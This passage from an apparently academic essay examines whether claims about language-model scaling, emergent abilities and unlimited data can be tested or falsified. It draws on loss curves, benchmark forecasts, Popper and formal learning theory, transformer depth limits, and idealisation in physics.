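They also used an ensemble of eight models to generate extra training text, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36, lower than the 3.43 their curve predicted for an infinitely large model. The curve may have been accurate for the method it described, but it was not a limit on the loss achievable with 200 million tokens.

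These limits are uncertain. The curve above has three adjustable constants and Kim and colleagues fitted it to only four model sizes, so almost any steadily falling set of points would have fitted well. Repeating the work with different random starting values moved the limit by at most 0.02, which suggests that noise had little effect but doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape far beyond 1.4 billion parameters. They also increased the data, using datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and estimated that the three main methods would have limits between 1.89 and 1.96 with unlimited data. That agrees with the theory that any good enough method would end up at the entropy of text. But each of the three curves was fitted to only four points, and for the two newer methods those points were themselves fitted limits. Kim and colleagues expect the curves to be noisy.

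### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Even a reliable loss curve is not enough to predict what a model can do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin draw on work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them.

Suppose a test counts an answer as right only if every token is right, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The model then gets a $k$-token answer right with probability $p^k$.

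| Chance of getting each token right | Whole five-token answer right | Whole ten-token answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% |

In the first column, the model improves steadily. In the last column, it seems unable to do the task until it suddenly can. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jump in arithmetic by GPT-family models disappeared when they scored each answer by the number of tokens that would have to change to make it correct, instead of by whether the whole answer was right. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a suitable score.

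Rushing and Gomez-Lavin treat this as a further problem for the strong hypothesis, because some of the abilities it was meant to explain may not have emerged suddenly. They accept that this doesn't explain away every case. A smooth score isn't always the one that matters. For example, a bank that uses a model to add up accounts gets little benefit from a total with nine of ten digits right.

But the same result makes forecasting easier. Someone who can predict the chance of getting each token right can calculate in advance when whole answers will start to be correct. In that case the ability was predictable, and researchers missed it because they were watching a score that stayed near zero. The objection to emergence therefore weakens the claim that forecasts of ability are impossible.

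Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, a problem that smoother scores don't solve. For example, journalists had reported that one model had an IQ of 150. An IQ score is informative about people because it correlates with their performance on many other tasks, but nobody had shown that it does so for language models. They compare the situation to the time before thermometers, when things were hot or cold but no one could measure how hot. A forecast that a model will score 90% on a test may be exact and still leave open whether the model can reason.

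### Forecasting test scores

Some people had already tried to forecast ability exactly. In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden published *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which used results from the GPT-3 paper, where Brown and colleagues had tested eight sizes of model on dozens of benchmarks. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that zero meant random guessing and one meant the best score that seemed achievable, then plotted them against each model's loss. The scores rose fairly smoothly as loss fell. Finnveden extended the curves and used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to convert loss into compute.

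Finnveden forecast that, if developers simply scaled up GPT-3's design, near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and that models would more likely than not reach them after five or six.

Google's PaLM provided the first good test in April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Finnveden added its scores to the old graph without changing the curves. The average over the groups of benchmarks was almost exactly on the trend, but PaLM did better than forecast on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and worse on questions about facts, on completing passages and on working out what pronouns refer to. Google had not published PaLM's loss on the same text, so Finnveden had to estimate it from the model's size and data, and an error in that estimate would have shifted every comparison.

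The longer-range forecast did worse. On two of GPT-3's benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 95.3% (HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages) and 96.3% (a set of difficult school science questions). If outside estimates are right, GPT-4 used less than 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, so it came close to the top of both tests with less than a tenth of the forecast compute. Better data and training methods probably explain much of the difference. The forecast was wrong but informative, because its estimate of the compute the old design would need provided a baseline for measuring the improvement.

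According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems of various difficulties. Most of these predictions were good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and it predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself.

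These forecasts specified an ability, a model and a measure, so they meet Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's standard. Their verdict applies to the strong hypothesis as its supporters usually state it, not to every forecast of ability. But OpenAI published its predictions together with the results, so readers can't tell whether it made others that failed. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions publicly before running an experiment, as many social scientists now do.

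The largest study of this kind tries to forecast what is attainable rather than what one model will score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results on six benchmarks for about 5,000 publicly available models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Models trained with the same compute often have very different scores, because developers do different things to them after the initial training. So for each amount of compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated a boundary that 98% of models should fall below. They gave the boundary an S-shape:

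$$q(z)=y_0+\frac{h}{1+e^{-(u+vz)}}$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, $y_0$ is the score of very small models, $y_0+h$ is the ceiling, and $u$ and $v$ determine where the curve rises and how steeply. For 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives attainable scores of 54% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, using four periods that ended in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

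That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure can detect only boundaries that are too low. A boundary that is much too high has 100% of models below it, which is still within two points of 98%. Zhang and colleagues also used a second measure that penalises a boundary for being too high. On that measure, their curve had about 21% less error on new models than a flat line that ignored compute. Knowing the compute therefore helps only moderately for these tests.

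They also ran the checks only at amounts of compute that the earlier period had covered. Their work is a good test of whether a boundary lasts from one year to the next, but it doesn't test whether anyone can predict what a model ten times larger will do, which is what people who argue about scaling want to know.

Mathematics did not follow this pattern. On the hardest MATH problems, the attainable score kept rising for the same compute. In a related analysis by size, the estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast of what 13 billion parameters could do in mathematics, based on the early results, would have been far too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training method could raise a boundary, and say the right response would be to fit it again. Refitting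 is sensible engineering, but if the forecaster fits a new boundary after each failure, only the individual boundaries are falsifiable, and not the general claim that compute determines what is attainable.

### A date for human-level prediction

A limit argument can become a dated forecast if someone adds the missing numbers. After GPT-3 appeared, an estimate on LessWrong did this for the idea that a model might predict text as well as a person. By that estimate, the model would need about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost $1 billion in 2038.

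Such an estimate needs a figure for people's loss when predicting text, a curve that converts this loss into compute, and a forecast of the price of compute. Each of these can be checked. For instance, outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million. At that price, 2.2 million times as much compute would cost about $11 trillion. For that cost to drop to $1 billion between 2020 and 2038, the price of compute has to fall by a factor of 11,000, or halve about every 16 months.

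The date depends heavily on the curve. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050, at which multiplying compute by 2.2 million cuts the loss by slightly more than half. If the exponent were 0.060, the same reduction would take only about 190,000 times the compute, and the date would move from 2038 to about 2033 if prices fell at the same rate. Steady improvement in training methods would also move the date, because the estimate extends the curve for GPT-3's recipe.

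Estimates of human performance have turned out to be the weakest part. Most came from studies in which people guessed letters one at a time, and researchers then had to convert the guesses into a loss. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of web text and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, models had passed the human level before anyone on LessWrong calculated when they would, though they hadn't matched people at most other things. So a forecast of when models will predict text as well as people could come true without settling any question about understanding, unless the forecaster also says what else a model at that level should be able to do.

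Still, the estimate is more useful than the argument it started from, that a perfect predictor would understand the world, because that argument contains no numbers to correct. With the estimate, a reader can see which number is wrong and what follows from correcting it.

### The faster fall of 2026

The loss measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, are the best recent test of whether such trends last. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress, because most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large dataset.

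Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated their two rates for the falling loss by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The later rate is about seven times the earlier one, but the ratio depends on the method. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology news site, gives METR's later range as four to ten times.

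After this change, a forecast that simply extended the old trend would have been wrong by years, even if it had correctly used four years of data. One of OpenAI's recent models had a loss of 0.76, and Pachocki expects important new abilities at 0.68 to 0.7. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, reaching that range would take about 2.7 to 3.6 years. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, it would take five or six months.

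It is much less clear that the change refutes a scaling law. A scaling law relates loss to compute, data or model size, but OpenAI's graph plots it against the date. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted the same losses against training compute. If OpenAI suddenly used far more compute, the loss could have fallen faster over time while staying on the same curve. If it used about as much as before, the curve must have moved. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

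gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks it should be the default explanation. If it is right, the slow years were the exception, and a line fitted to them was a poor guide to what the method could do.

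The bend in the graph may also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out dataset is small. Some people were also concerned that the graph doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the result, and the loss record Kaplan published for Anthropic in December gives his view some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, and warns that the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

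The measures of ability did not change trend when loss did, which is a more serious problem for anyone who uses loss to forecast ability. METR found no matching break in its own index of model capabilities or in Epoch AI's. Abilities had accelerated earlier, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of four measures at around the time developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

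METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output. The indices let models write as much as they need, so a model that reasons effectively over thousands of tokens can score much higher than another with the same loss. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is correct, a forecast of ability needs at least two trends, one for predicting the next token and one for making good use of many tokens. The second has no generally accepted scaling law.

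Measured trends are still useful. The prediction that loss would keep falling at 0.022 a year was wrong, and everyone could see this within months. But the new line will need replacing too, because at 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years, which the entropy of the code rules out.

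## Which claims about unlimited resources an observation could refute

A claim about unlimited resources, unlike a measured trend, rarely contains a number that a measurement could contradict. An observation could still refute some of these claims, depending mainly on how they use the words "every" and "some".

Four forms of claim are common in these debates. In the table, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ¬ means "not". The letter $r$ stands for an amount of resources or training, $m$ for a learner, $t$ for a test and $q$ for a problem. A form-only learner is one trained on text alone, like the octopus.

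| Claim | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No amount of resources gives a model ability X | $\forall r\ \neg X(r)$ | No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" |
| Some amount of resources gives a model ability X | $\exists r\ X(r)$ | With enough text, a model could write a scientific paper |
| Every form-only learner fails some test | $\forall m\ \exists t\ \text{Fails}(m,t)$ | Conversation will eventually expose any such learner |
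| For every amount of training, there is a problem the model cannot solve in one step | $\forall r\ \exists q\ \neg\text{Solves}(r,q)$ | However long its training, GPT-3 would get some sum wrong if it had to answer at once |

### Prohibitions and existence claims

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, compares laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy implies that there is no perpetual motion machine, so one working machine would refute it. The claim that no amount of resources would give a model a certain ability has the same form, so one model with that ability refutes it. GPT-3 refuted such a claim about three plus five, and LeCun's claim about the object on the table could be refuted in the same way.

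Establishing that a model has an ability can take many answers. Popper noted that a finite run of results never strictly contradicts a statement about probability, since even a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row. Scientists therefore have to decide to treat very improbable results as ruled out. This decision is easy with addition. GPT-3 got 2,000 random two-digit sums right. If it could do only 99% of such sums, the chance of that result would be $0.99^{2000}$, or less than two in a billion.

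An observation could verify, but not refute, the claim that some amount of resources gives a model X. Popper's example of such a claim is "There are white ravens". Finding one white raven would verify it, but no number of black ravens would refute it, because a white one could be anywhere and "we cannot search the whole world". He called such statements metaphysical because no observation could contradict them.

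Some philosophers objected that a statement about ravens is obviously empirical. Popper answered in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) with the theory that some Latin verse makes the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right way at the right time and place. He was sure this was false, but no failed recital could show it, because there would always be another verse or another place to try. Similarly, someone who expects X from a large enough model can always point to a larger one if one model fails.

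An existence claim can become testable as part of a wider theory. Chemists had searched for element 72, now called hafnium, without success until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Similarly, if someone could derive from a scaling law how much compute a language model needs to have X, they could predict that a model trained in a stated way with, for example, 10²⁷ operations will have X. The first such model without X would refute the prediction.

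A sceptic who says that no amount of data and compute will produce X exactly contradicts an optimist who says that some amount will, but an observation can refute only the sceptic. However long X fails to appear, the optimist can say that it needs more data or compute. This doesn't make the sceptic more likely to be right, but it means that the record of refuted claims will include claims by sceptics and none of this kind by optimists, however often the optimists are wrong.

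### Claims that combine "every" and "some"

The claim that a particular learner fails some test is an existence claim, so one failure would verify it, but a thousand passes would not refute it because the learner could still fail the next test. No finite set of observations could verify or refute the broader claim that every form-only learner fails some test. One learner's failure doesn't verify it, because a different learner might never fail.

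Popper once suggested that all claims of this form are untestable, but later corrected himself. "Every toss that lands heads is followed immediately by one that lands tails" has the same form, and two heads in a row refute it. Such claims are untestable only if the second event can come arbitrarily late, as in "every toss that lands heads is followed sooner or later by one that lands tails". Koller's statement that conversation will "eventually" expose the learner has no time limit either. If he had said "within a thousand messages", a form-only learner that remained unexposed after a thousand messages would have refuted his claim.

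Another way to make the claim testable is to name the test, which reverses the order of "every" and "some":

$$\exists t\ \forall m\ \text{Fails}(m,t)$$

The claim that a single test defeats every form-only learner is stronger than the original claim, which allows each learner to fail a different test. Choudhury's summary of Bender and Koller's view, quoted in *To Dissect an Octopus*, could mean either, since it mentions the octopus test only as an example. Once someone names the test, the stronger claim rules out any form-only learner passing it, so one that passes refutes the claim. Bender and Koller risked refutation this way only with specific tasks such as the arithmetic prompt.

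### Arithmetic in one step

The order of "every" and "some" also matters for a limit that follows from how language models work. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) each time they choose a token. Training changes the parameters within the layers but does not add layers, which limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before producing a token.

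Suppose that each layer of a much simpler network can only add numbers in pairs. Three layers can total a list of eight numbers, because the first layer turns eight numbers into four, the second turns four into two, and the third turns two into one. A ninth number is too many. In general, a network with $L$ layers can total a list of $n$ numbers only if $n$ is at most $2^L$. Compare these two statements:

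$$\forall L\ \exists n\ (n>2^L)\qquad\qquad\exists n\ \forall L\ (n>2^L)$$

The left-hand statement, that every network has some list that is too long for it, is true because a list of $2^L+1$ numbers is too long for it. The right-hand statement, that some list is too long for every network, is false because a network with enough layers can handle any given list.

The same reversal turns a true claim about training into a false one. Training might get a network fixed at three layers to memorise the totals of some longer lists, but it has room for only finitely many. So for every amount of training, there is some list that the network can't total in one step. The much stronger claim that there is one list it couldn't total in one step after any amount of training is false, because its developers could train it on that list's total. Success on any particular sum is therefore compatible with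 the true claim. GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right, and someone who concluded from this that no later model could do them in one step would have been making the stronger claim.

Real transformers can do more in each layer than this network, and long lists of additions are not especially hard for them. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied nested expressions such as 7 × (6 + 9). They kept only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, to keep the answer short. For example, 7 × (6 + 9) is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11.

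They proved a limit on models with any fixed number of layers. Even if a model's width, which is how many numbers it carries from layer to layer, grows as fast as any chosen power of the expression's length, there is some length at which no such model can answer every expression in one step, whatever its parameters. The proof assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most experts believed but nobody had proved at the time. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites later limits on transformers that don't depend on an unproved assumption.

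A wide enough transformer with the same number of layers could handle expressions of any given length, so the theorem does not identify an expression that every transformer gets wrong. But *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) explains that the transformer's size would have to grow faster than any power of the length.

The limit also applies only to answers given in one step. When a model writes down an intermediate result, that text goes back through all the layers, so each extra token allows more calculation. Feng and colleagues proved that for any length of expression there is a five-layer transformer that can write out a correct solution, and that its width doesn't need to grow with the length. But the parameters can differ from one length to the next, so the theorem doesn't provide one model for all lengths. It also doesn't show that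 training would find the right parameters. In their experiments, models trained to write out their working on expressions with up to 15 numbers could handle at most 18.

No observation could refute the claim that every model has some problem it can't solve in one step, but the reasoning behind it gives testable predictions once someone specifies the model's depth and the input's length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that the accuracy of models working without written steps fell, as expected, to the best a shallow calculation can achieve once the input became too long for their depth.

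Bender and Koller's claim about form-only learners combines "every" and "some" in the same way, but it has much weaker support. It depends on an unproved premise about what it takes to hold a conversation, whereas the limit on arithmetic follows from the design of the network and some mathematics.

### Reaching the right answer without knowing it

The philosopher Kevin Kelly has developed a more general account of what observations can settle. A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, the evidence will eventually prove it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, the evidence will eventually disprove it. A claim that is both is decidable. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, use the example of someone watching an unknown computer program run. The observer can verify that the program will eventually stop, but not that it will run for ever.

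"Refutable" in this sense is stricter than "falsifiable". Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, discuss the claim that no swan is grey but at least one is black. A grey swan would contradict the claim, so it is falsifiable. But if every swan is white, the claim is false and no observation will show that. Many opinions about language models are like this. Someone may believe that enough text will let a model write great novels but that no amount will let it make a scientific discovery. A discovery would contradict this belief. But if models never do either, the belief is false and no observation will show that it is.

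By Kelly's other standard, a claim is decidable in the limit if researchers have a method that is sure to reach the right answer eventually and keep it, even if they can't tell when this has happened. If researchers test larger and larger models for X, and each test gives a clear result, they can say "no amount of resources gives X" until a model has X, then change their minds permanently. They would be right in the end whether or not X appeared. The dispute between the sceptic and the optimist is therefore decidable in the limit.

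Some claims that no observation could contradict are still decidable in the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes ornithologists who know that either all ravens are black with finitely many exceptions or all are white with finitely many exceptions. Any sample fits both hypotheses, since birds of the other colour could be the exceptions. But if they switch hypotheses only when more than 70% of the ravens seen so far have the other colour, they will eventually settle on the right one. The method works only because they know in advance that one of the two is true.

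Other questions can't be settled even by this standard. Schulte and Juhl ask whether there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. They imagine a demon who controls what physicists find. The demon reveals new particles until the physicists conclude that there are infinitely many kinds, then reveals nothing new until they conclude that the number is finite, then starts again. The physicists either keep changing their minds forever or settle on an answer that the demon can make wrong.

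The claim that every form-only learner fails some test is just as hard to settle. A demon could let one learner pass every test until the researchers decided that it would never fail, then make it fail and do the same with the next learner. If the researchers reach this conclusion about each learner in turn, every learner eventually fails, so the claim is true even though they keep deciding that it is false. If they stop reaching it, the current learner passes forever, so the claim is false even though they no longer say so.

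Decidability in the limit is little use to anyone who needs a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an old criticism that a method can be guaranteed to succeed eventually and still behave absurdly in the short run. Researchers who say "X will never appear" and change their answer only when it does will end up right but give no warning.

### Evidence against a claim that cannot be refuted

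Popper went further in discussing the Devil, arguing that in an infinite universe almost any existence claim is practically certain to be true, so observations could never even lower its probability. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, can reply that this depends on the probabilities a person starts with. For them, evidence can count heavily against a claim without refuting it. Patrick Suppes made a related complaint in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1998), calling it an "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept in accounts of scientific inquiry.

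Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that X will appear somewhere in the next ten tenfold increases in compute, and that each increase is equally likely to be the one that produces it. Each then has a probability of 0.05. Six increases go by without X. The four that remain have a total probability of 0.2, and the probability that X appears in none of the ten is still 0.5. Since the other possibilities have gone, the new probability that X will appear within the range is

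$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.5}\approx0.29$$

After $k$ increases without X, the same calculation gives $(10-k)/(20-k)$.

| Increases without X | Chance that X appears within the ten | Chance that X appears at the next increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.059 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.071 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

The last column rises while the middle one falls. After each disappointment, an optimist can therefore become less confident that X will ever appear and still consistently say that the next model is more likely to have X than the last one was. Evidence of this kind also builds up slowly, since six tenfold increases in compute from GPT-3 would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 15,000 times the outside estimates for GPT-4.

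How much the failures lower the probability depends on the stated range. If the 50% covered 100 tenfold increases instead of ten, six failures would lower it only to 48%. Nobody can spread it equally over an unlimited number of increases, because any equal share above zero would add up to more than 100%. A person could give later increases less probability, for example 25% for the first, 12.5% for the second and half as much each time after that. These also add up to 50%, but six failures would lower the probability to about 1.5%. All three people could say "some amount of resources will give a model X" and mean it. How much the failures should count against them depends on where they expected X to appear, which the sentence does not specify.

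Koller's claim lacks a different number, the rate at which a form-only learner should fail. Suppose someone thinks a learner is equally likely to be one that never fails or one with a gap in its understanding that makes it fail one test in ten. If it passes 50 independent tests, the probability of the gap falls from 50% to about 0.5%, because a learner with the gap would pass them all only about one time in 200. But if the gap made the learner fail only one test in a million, 50 passes would leave the probability at almost exactly 50%.

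## Whether an unlimited case tells us anything about finite machines

A claim about unlimited data can be clear, and even provable, without being true of any real model, because an infinite system can differ from every finite one. An infinitely large rotor could hold up a helicopter without turning, but any rotor an engineer could build has to turn. Yet physicists often treat a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules and get almost exactly the right answers. Anyone who reasons from a learner with unlimited text needs to know whether it is more like the rotor or the gas.

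### Long ellipsoids and infinite cylinders

Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which people often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of a system. An idealisation, in his narrower use of the word, is a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the first. For example, when a stone starts to fall through air, its speed is roughly the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the time. That formula is an approximation. An imaginary stone falling in a vacuum, where the formula is exactly right, is an idealisation.

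Taking a quantity to infinity doesn't always produce a suitable second system. Norton enlarges a sphere of radius 1 in three ways. He lengthens it into a capsule by putting a cylinder between its halves, stretches it in one direction into an ellipsoid, or inflates it in every direction. The table gives the surface area divided by the volume.

| Total length | Capsule | Ellipsoid | Inflated sphere |
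|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 2.07 | 2.37 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 0.03 |
| Value the ratio approaches | 2 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.36 | 0 |
| Ratio for the infinite shape | 2 (cylinder) | 2 (cylinder) | No such shape |

The capsules behave well. As they grow, their ratio approaches that of an infinite cylinder, so the cylinder is a good idealisation of a long capsule. The ellipsoids also turn into an infinite cylinder, but their ratio approaches a different number. An ellipsoid that extends a distance $a$ either side of its centre has a volume of $4\pi a/3$, and its surface area gets ever closer to $\pi^2a$, so the ratio approaches

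$$\frac{\pi^2a}{4\pi a/3}=\frac{3\pi}{4}$$

An ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, so however far it is stretched, it has only two-thirds of the volume of a cylinder of the same length and width. The infinite cylinder's surface-to-volume ratio is accurate for long capsules but about 15% too low for long ellipsoids. The inflated spheres have no infinite version, because every point on its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and any two points in space are a finite distance apart.

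The irreducible loss in a scaling law is an approximation in Norton's sense. If the fitted curve is right, the losses of real models approach it, and the number is useful whether or not an infinite model makes sense. People who describe a model with unlimited size and data are attempting an idealisation, and there may be no such model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens uses a share $N/(N+D)$ of its parameters for memorising. If the model grows without limit while the data stay fixed, the share approaches 1. If only the data grow, it approaches 0, and if both grow while staying roughly equal, it stays near one half. Each is a way of approaching "infinite model, infinite data", but each implies a different model.

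### What should appear on the way to the limit

Physicists and philosophers have argued for decades about when an infinite model can teach them about finite things. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (Landsman, 2013) discusses Earman's Principle, named after the philosopher John Earman, under which an effect isn't physically genuine "if it disappears when the idealizations are removed". In the examples examined in *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011), any striking behavior of an infinite system already appears in a weaker form in large finite ones. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield considers only the weaker form physically real.

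Whether we can see the weaker version depends on what we measure. Landsman repeats an example of Butterfield's, a graph that runs flat at −1, climbs in a straight line to 1 and then runs flat again. The climb starts at $-1/N$ and ends at $1/N$, so its slope is $N$. As $N$ grows, the climb gets steeper, and in the limit it becomes a jump. Someone who checks only for a jump will find none at any finite $N$, however large, so the infinite case will look completely different. Measuring the slope as $N$ grows would show them that the graph is approaching a jump.

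The same choice arises with the perfect text predictor. Probably no model that anyone trains will ever have exactly the right probabilities, so a person who looks only for exact correctness will find no connection between real models and the perfect one. But the divergence between a model's probabilities and the true ones can shrink steadily, just as the ramp can get steadily steeper.

Landsman considers a case that seems to break both rules. The atoms in a magnet line up in one of two equally good directions. According to the usual quantum theory, a finite magnet in its lowest-energy state should favour neither direction, and only an infinite magnet can favour one over the other. Yet the atoms in real magnets, which are finite, do line up in one direction. Landsman argues that as a magnet gets larger, it becomes so sensitive that a minute disturbance can tip it one way. On this account,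 the finite theory gets real magnets wrong because it leaves out the disturbance.

How quickly a system approaches its limit matters as much as whether it does, because an effect that appears at some finite size may need an absurdly large one. Palacios (2018), in *Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!*, accepts that physicists can treat boiling water as if it had infinitely many molecules, because a real kettle already has enough of them. But physicists also let time run to infinity to explain why a gas settles down, and Palacios finds that this result may hold approximately after a finite time that is still longer than any realistic timescale.

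Butterfield also points out that many models stop being realistic long before they reach the limit. One of his examples is a roulette wheel that spins faster and faster. Newton's physics describes an ordinary wheel well but would fail as the rim approached the speed of light. Unlimited text has a similar problem. Writing 100,000 times as much English as now exists would take a very long time, and the language would change meanwhile, so waiting would never produce an endless supply of today's English.

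These arguments suggest a test. A claim that a learner with unlimited data would have some property is informative about real models only if its defender can answer three questions:

1. What grows, what stays fixed, and in what order?
2. Do finite learners get steadily closer to having the property as they grow?
3. Do they get close with an amount of data that someone could collect?

The program that only counts how often each token follows each context does well on the first two questions, because its method is fully specified and its predictions get steadily closer to perfect as it sees more text. But it fails the third. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ contexts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones vastly outnumber the roughly 10 trillion that a very large collection of text could contain. The program would therefore have no prediction for almost any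 new passage, while a neural network trained on the same text would do quite well. Both could approach the same limit, so we can't deduce this difference from the limit alone.

### Perfect chess on an impossible computer

The best argument for reasoning about unlimited computing power comes from chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite if a game counts as a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program marks each final position as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards, assuming at each earlier position that the player to move will choose the best result available. Shannon put the number of possible games at around 10¹²⁰. A computer that examined a billion billion games a second would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years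 to get through them all.

Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. He was writing about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and he correctly worked out that someone was hiding inside it. But he also thought he could prove by reasoning alone that machine chess was impossible. In arithmetic, he wrote, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so wheels and gears can carry it out, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last. Poe had noticed the real difficulty, the number of possible continuations, but wrongly concluded that no machine could overcome it.

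Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the contrast to defend what he calls unbounded analysis, which means working out how a program would behave with more computing power than anyone could ever build. He argues that someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is still confused about what kind of work the problem involves. Unlike Shannon, Poe was confused in this way. But Yudkowsky also points out that it took another 47 years and several new ideas for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. One of those ideas was alpha–beta pruning, which lets a program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. Shannon's program showed that Poe was wrong about what machines could do in principle, but it didn't show when a machine would play well.

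An impossibility result carries over to real machines more easily than a possibility result. If no computer of any finite size could do a task, no real computer can do it. But "unlimited" must then mean "as large a finite amount as you like", because an actually infinite system can have faults that no finite one shares. For example, Norton describes an infinite line of weights joined by springs, which can start moving by itself, although every such finite line conserves energy.

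People who do unbounded analysis therefore often require the unbounded program to be the limit of bounded ones. Shannon's program meets this condition. He also described a practical version that looks only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, partly by counting pieces. Looking further ahead generally improves play, and looking all the way to the end makes it perfect. Excellent chess turned out to need only a tiny part of the full search, so people could build machines that played excellently, though not perfectly.

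Some imaginary machines don't meet the condition. Arbital's online reference entry *Hypercomputer* uses the term for a machine that could answer questions that finite computers can't answer even in the limit of unlimited size. The usual example is the halting problem, which is to determine, with a single method, whether any given program will ever stop. If a thought experiment gives a learner this power, the learner's achievements aren't evidence about what a very large language model could do.

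Solomonoff induction falls between these cases. It is an ideal method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. Running it exactly would take a hypercomputer, but finite computers can approximate it more and more closely. However, no general method can work out how long the approximation must run to get within a given distance of the ideal. Solomonoff induction therefore satisfies the second question in the test but leaves the third unanswered.

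An unbounded solution can also lack a procedure. A programmer might propose a chess program that always picks the move with the greatest "goodness" without saying how to calculate goodness. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because there would be no calculation to run. Shannon specified every step, but people usually describe the perfect text predictor only by its result, zero divergence, and give no way of reaching it.

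### A table of every conversation

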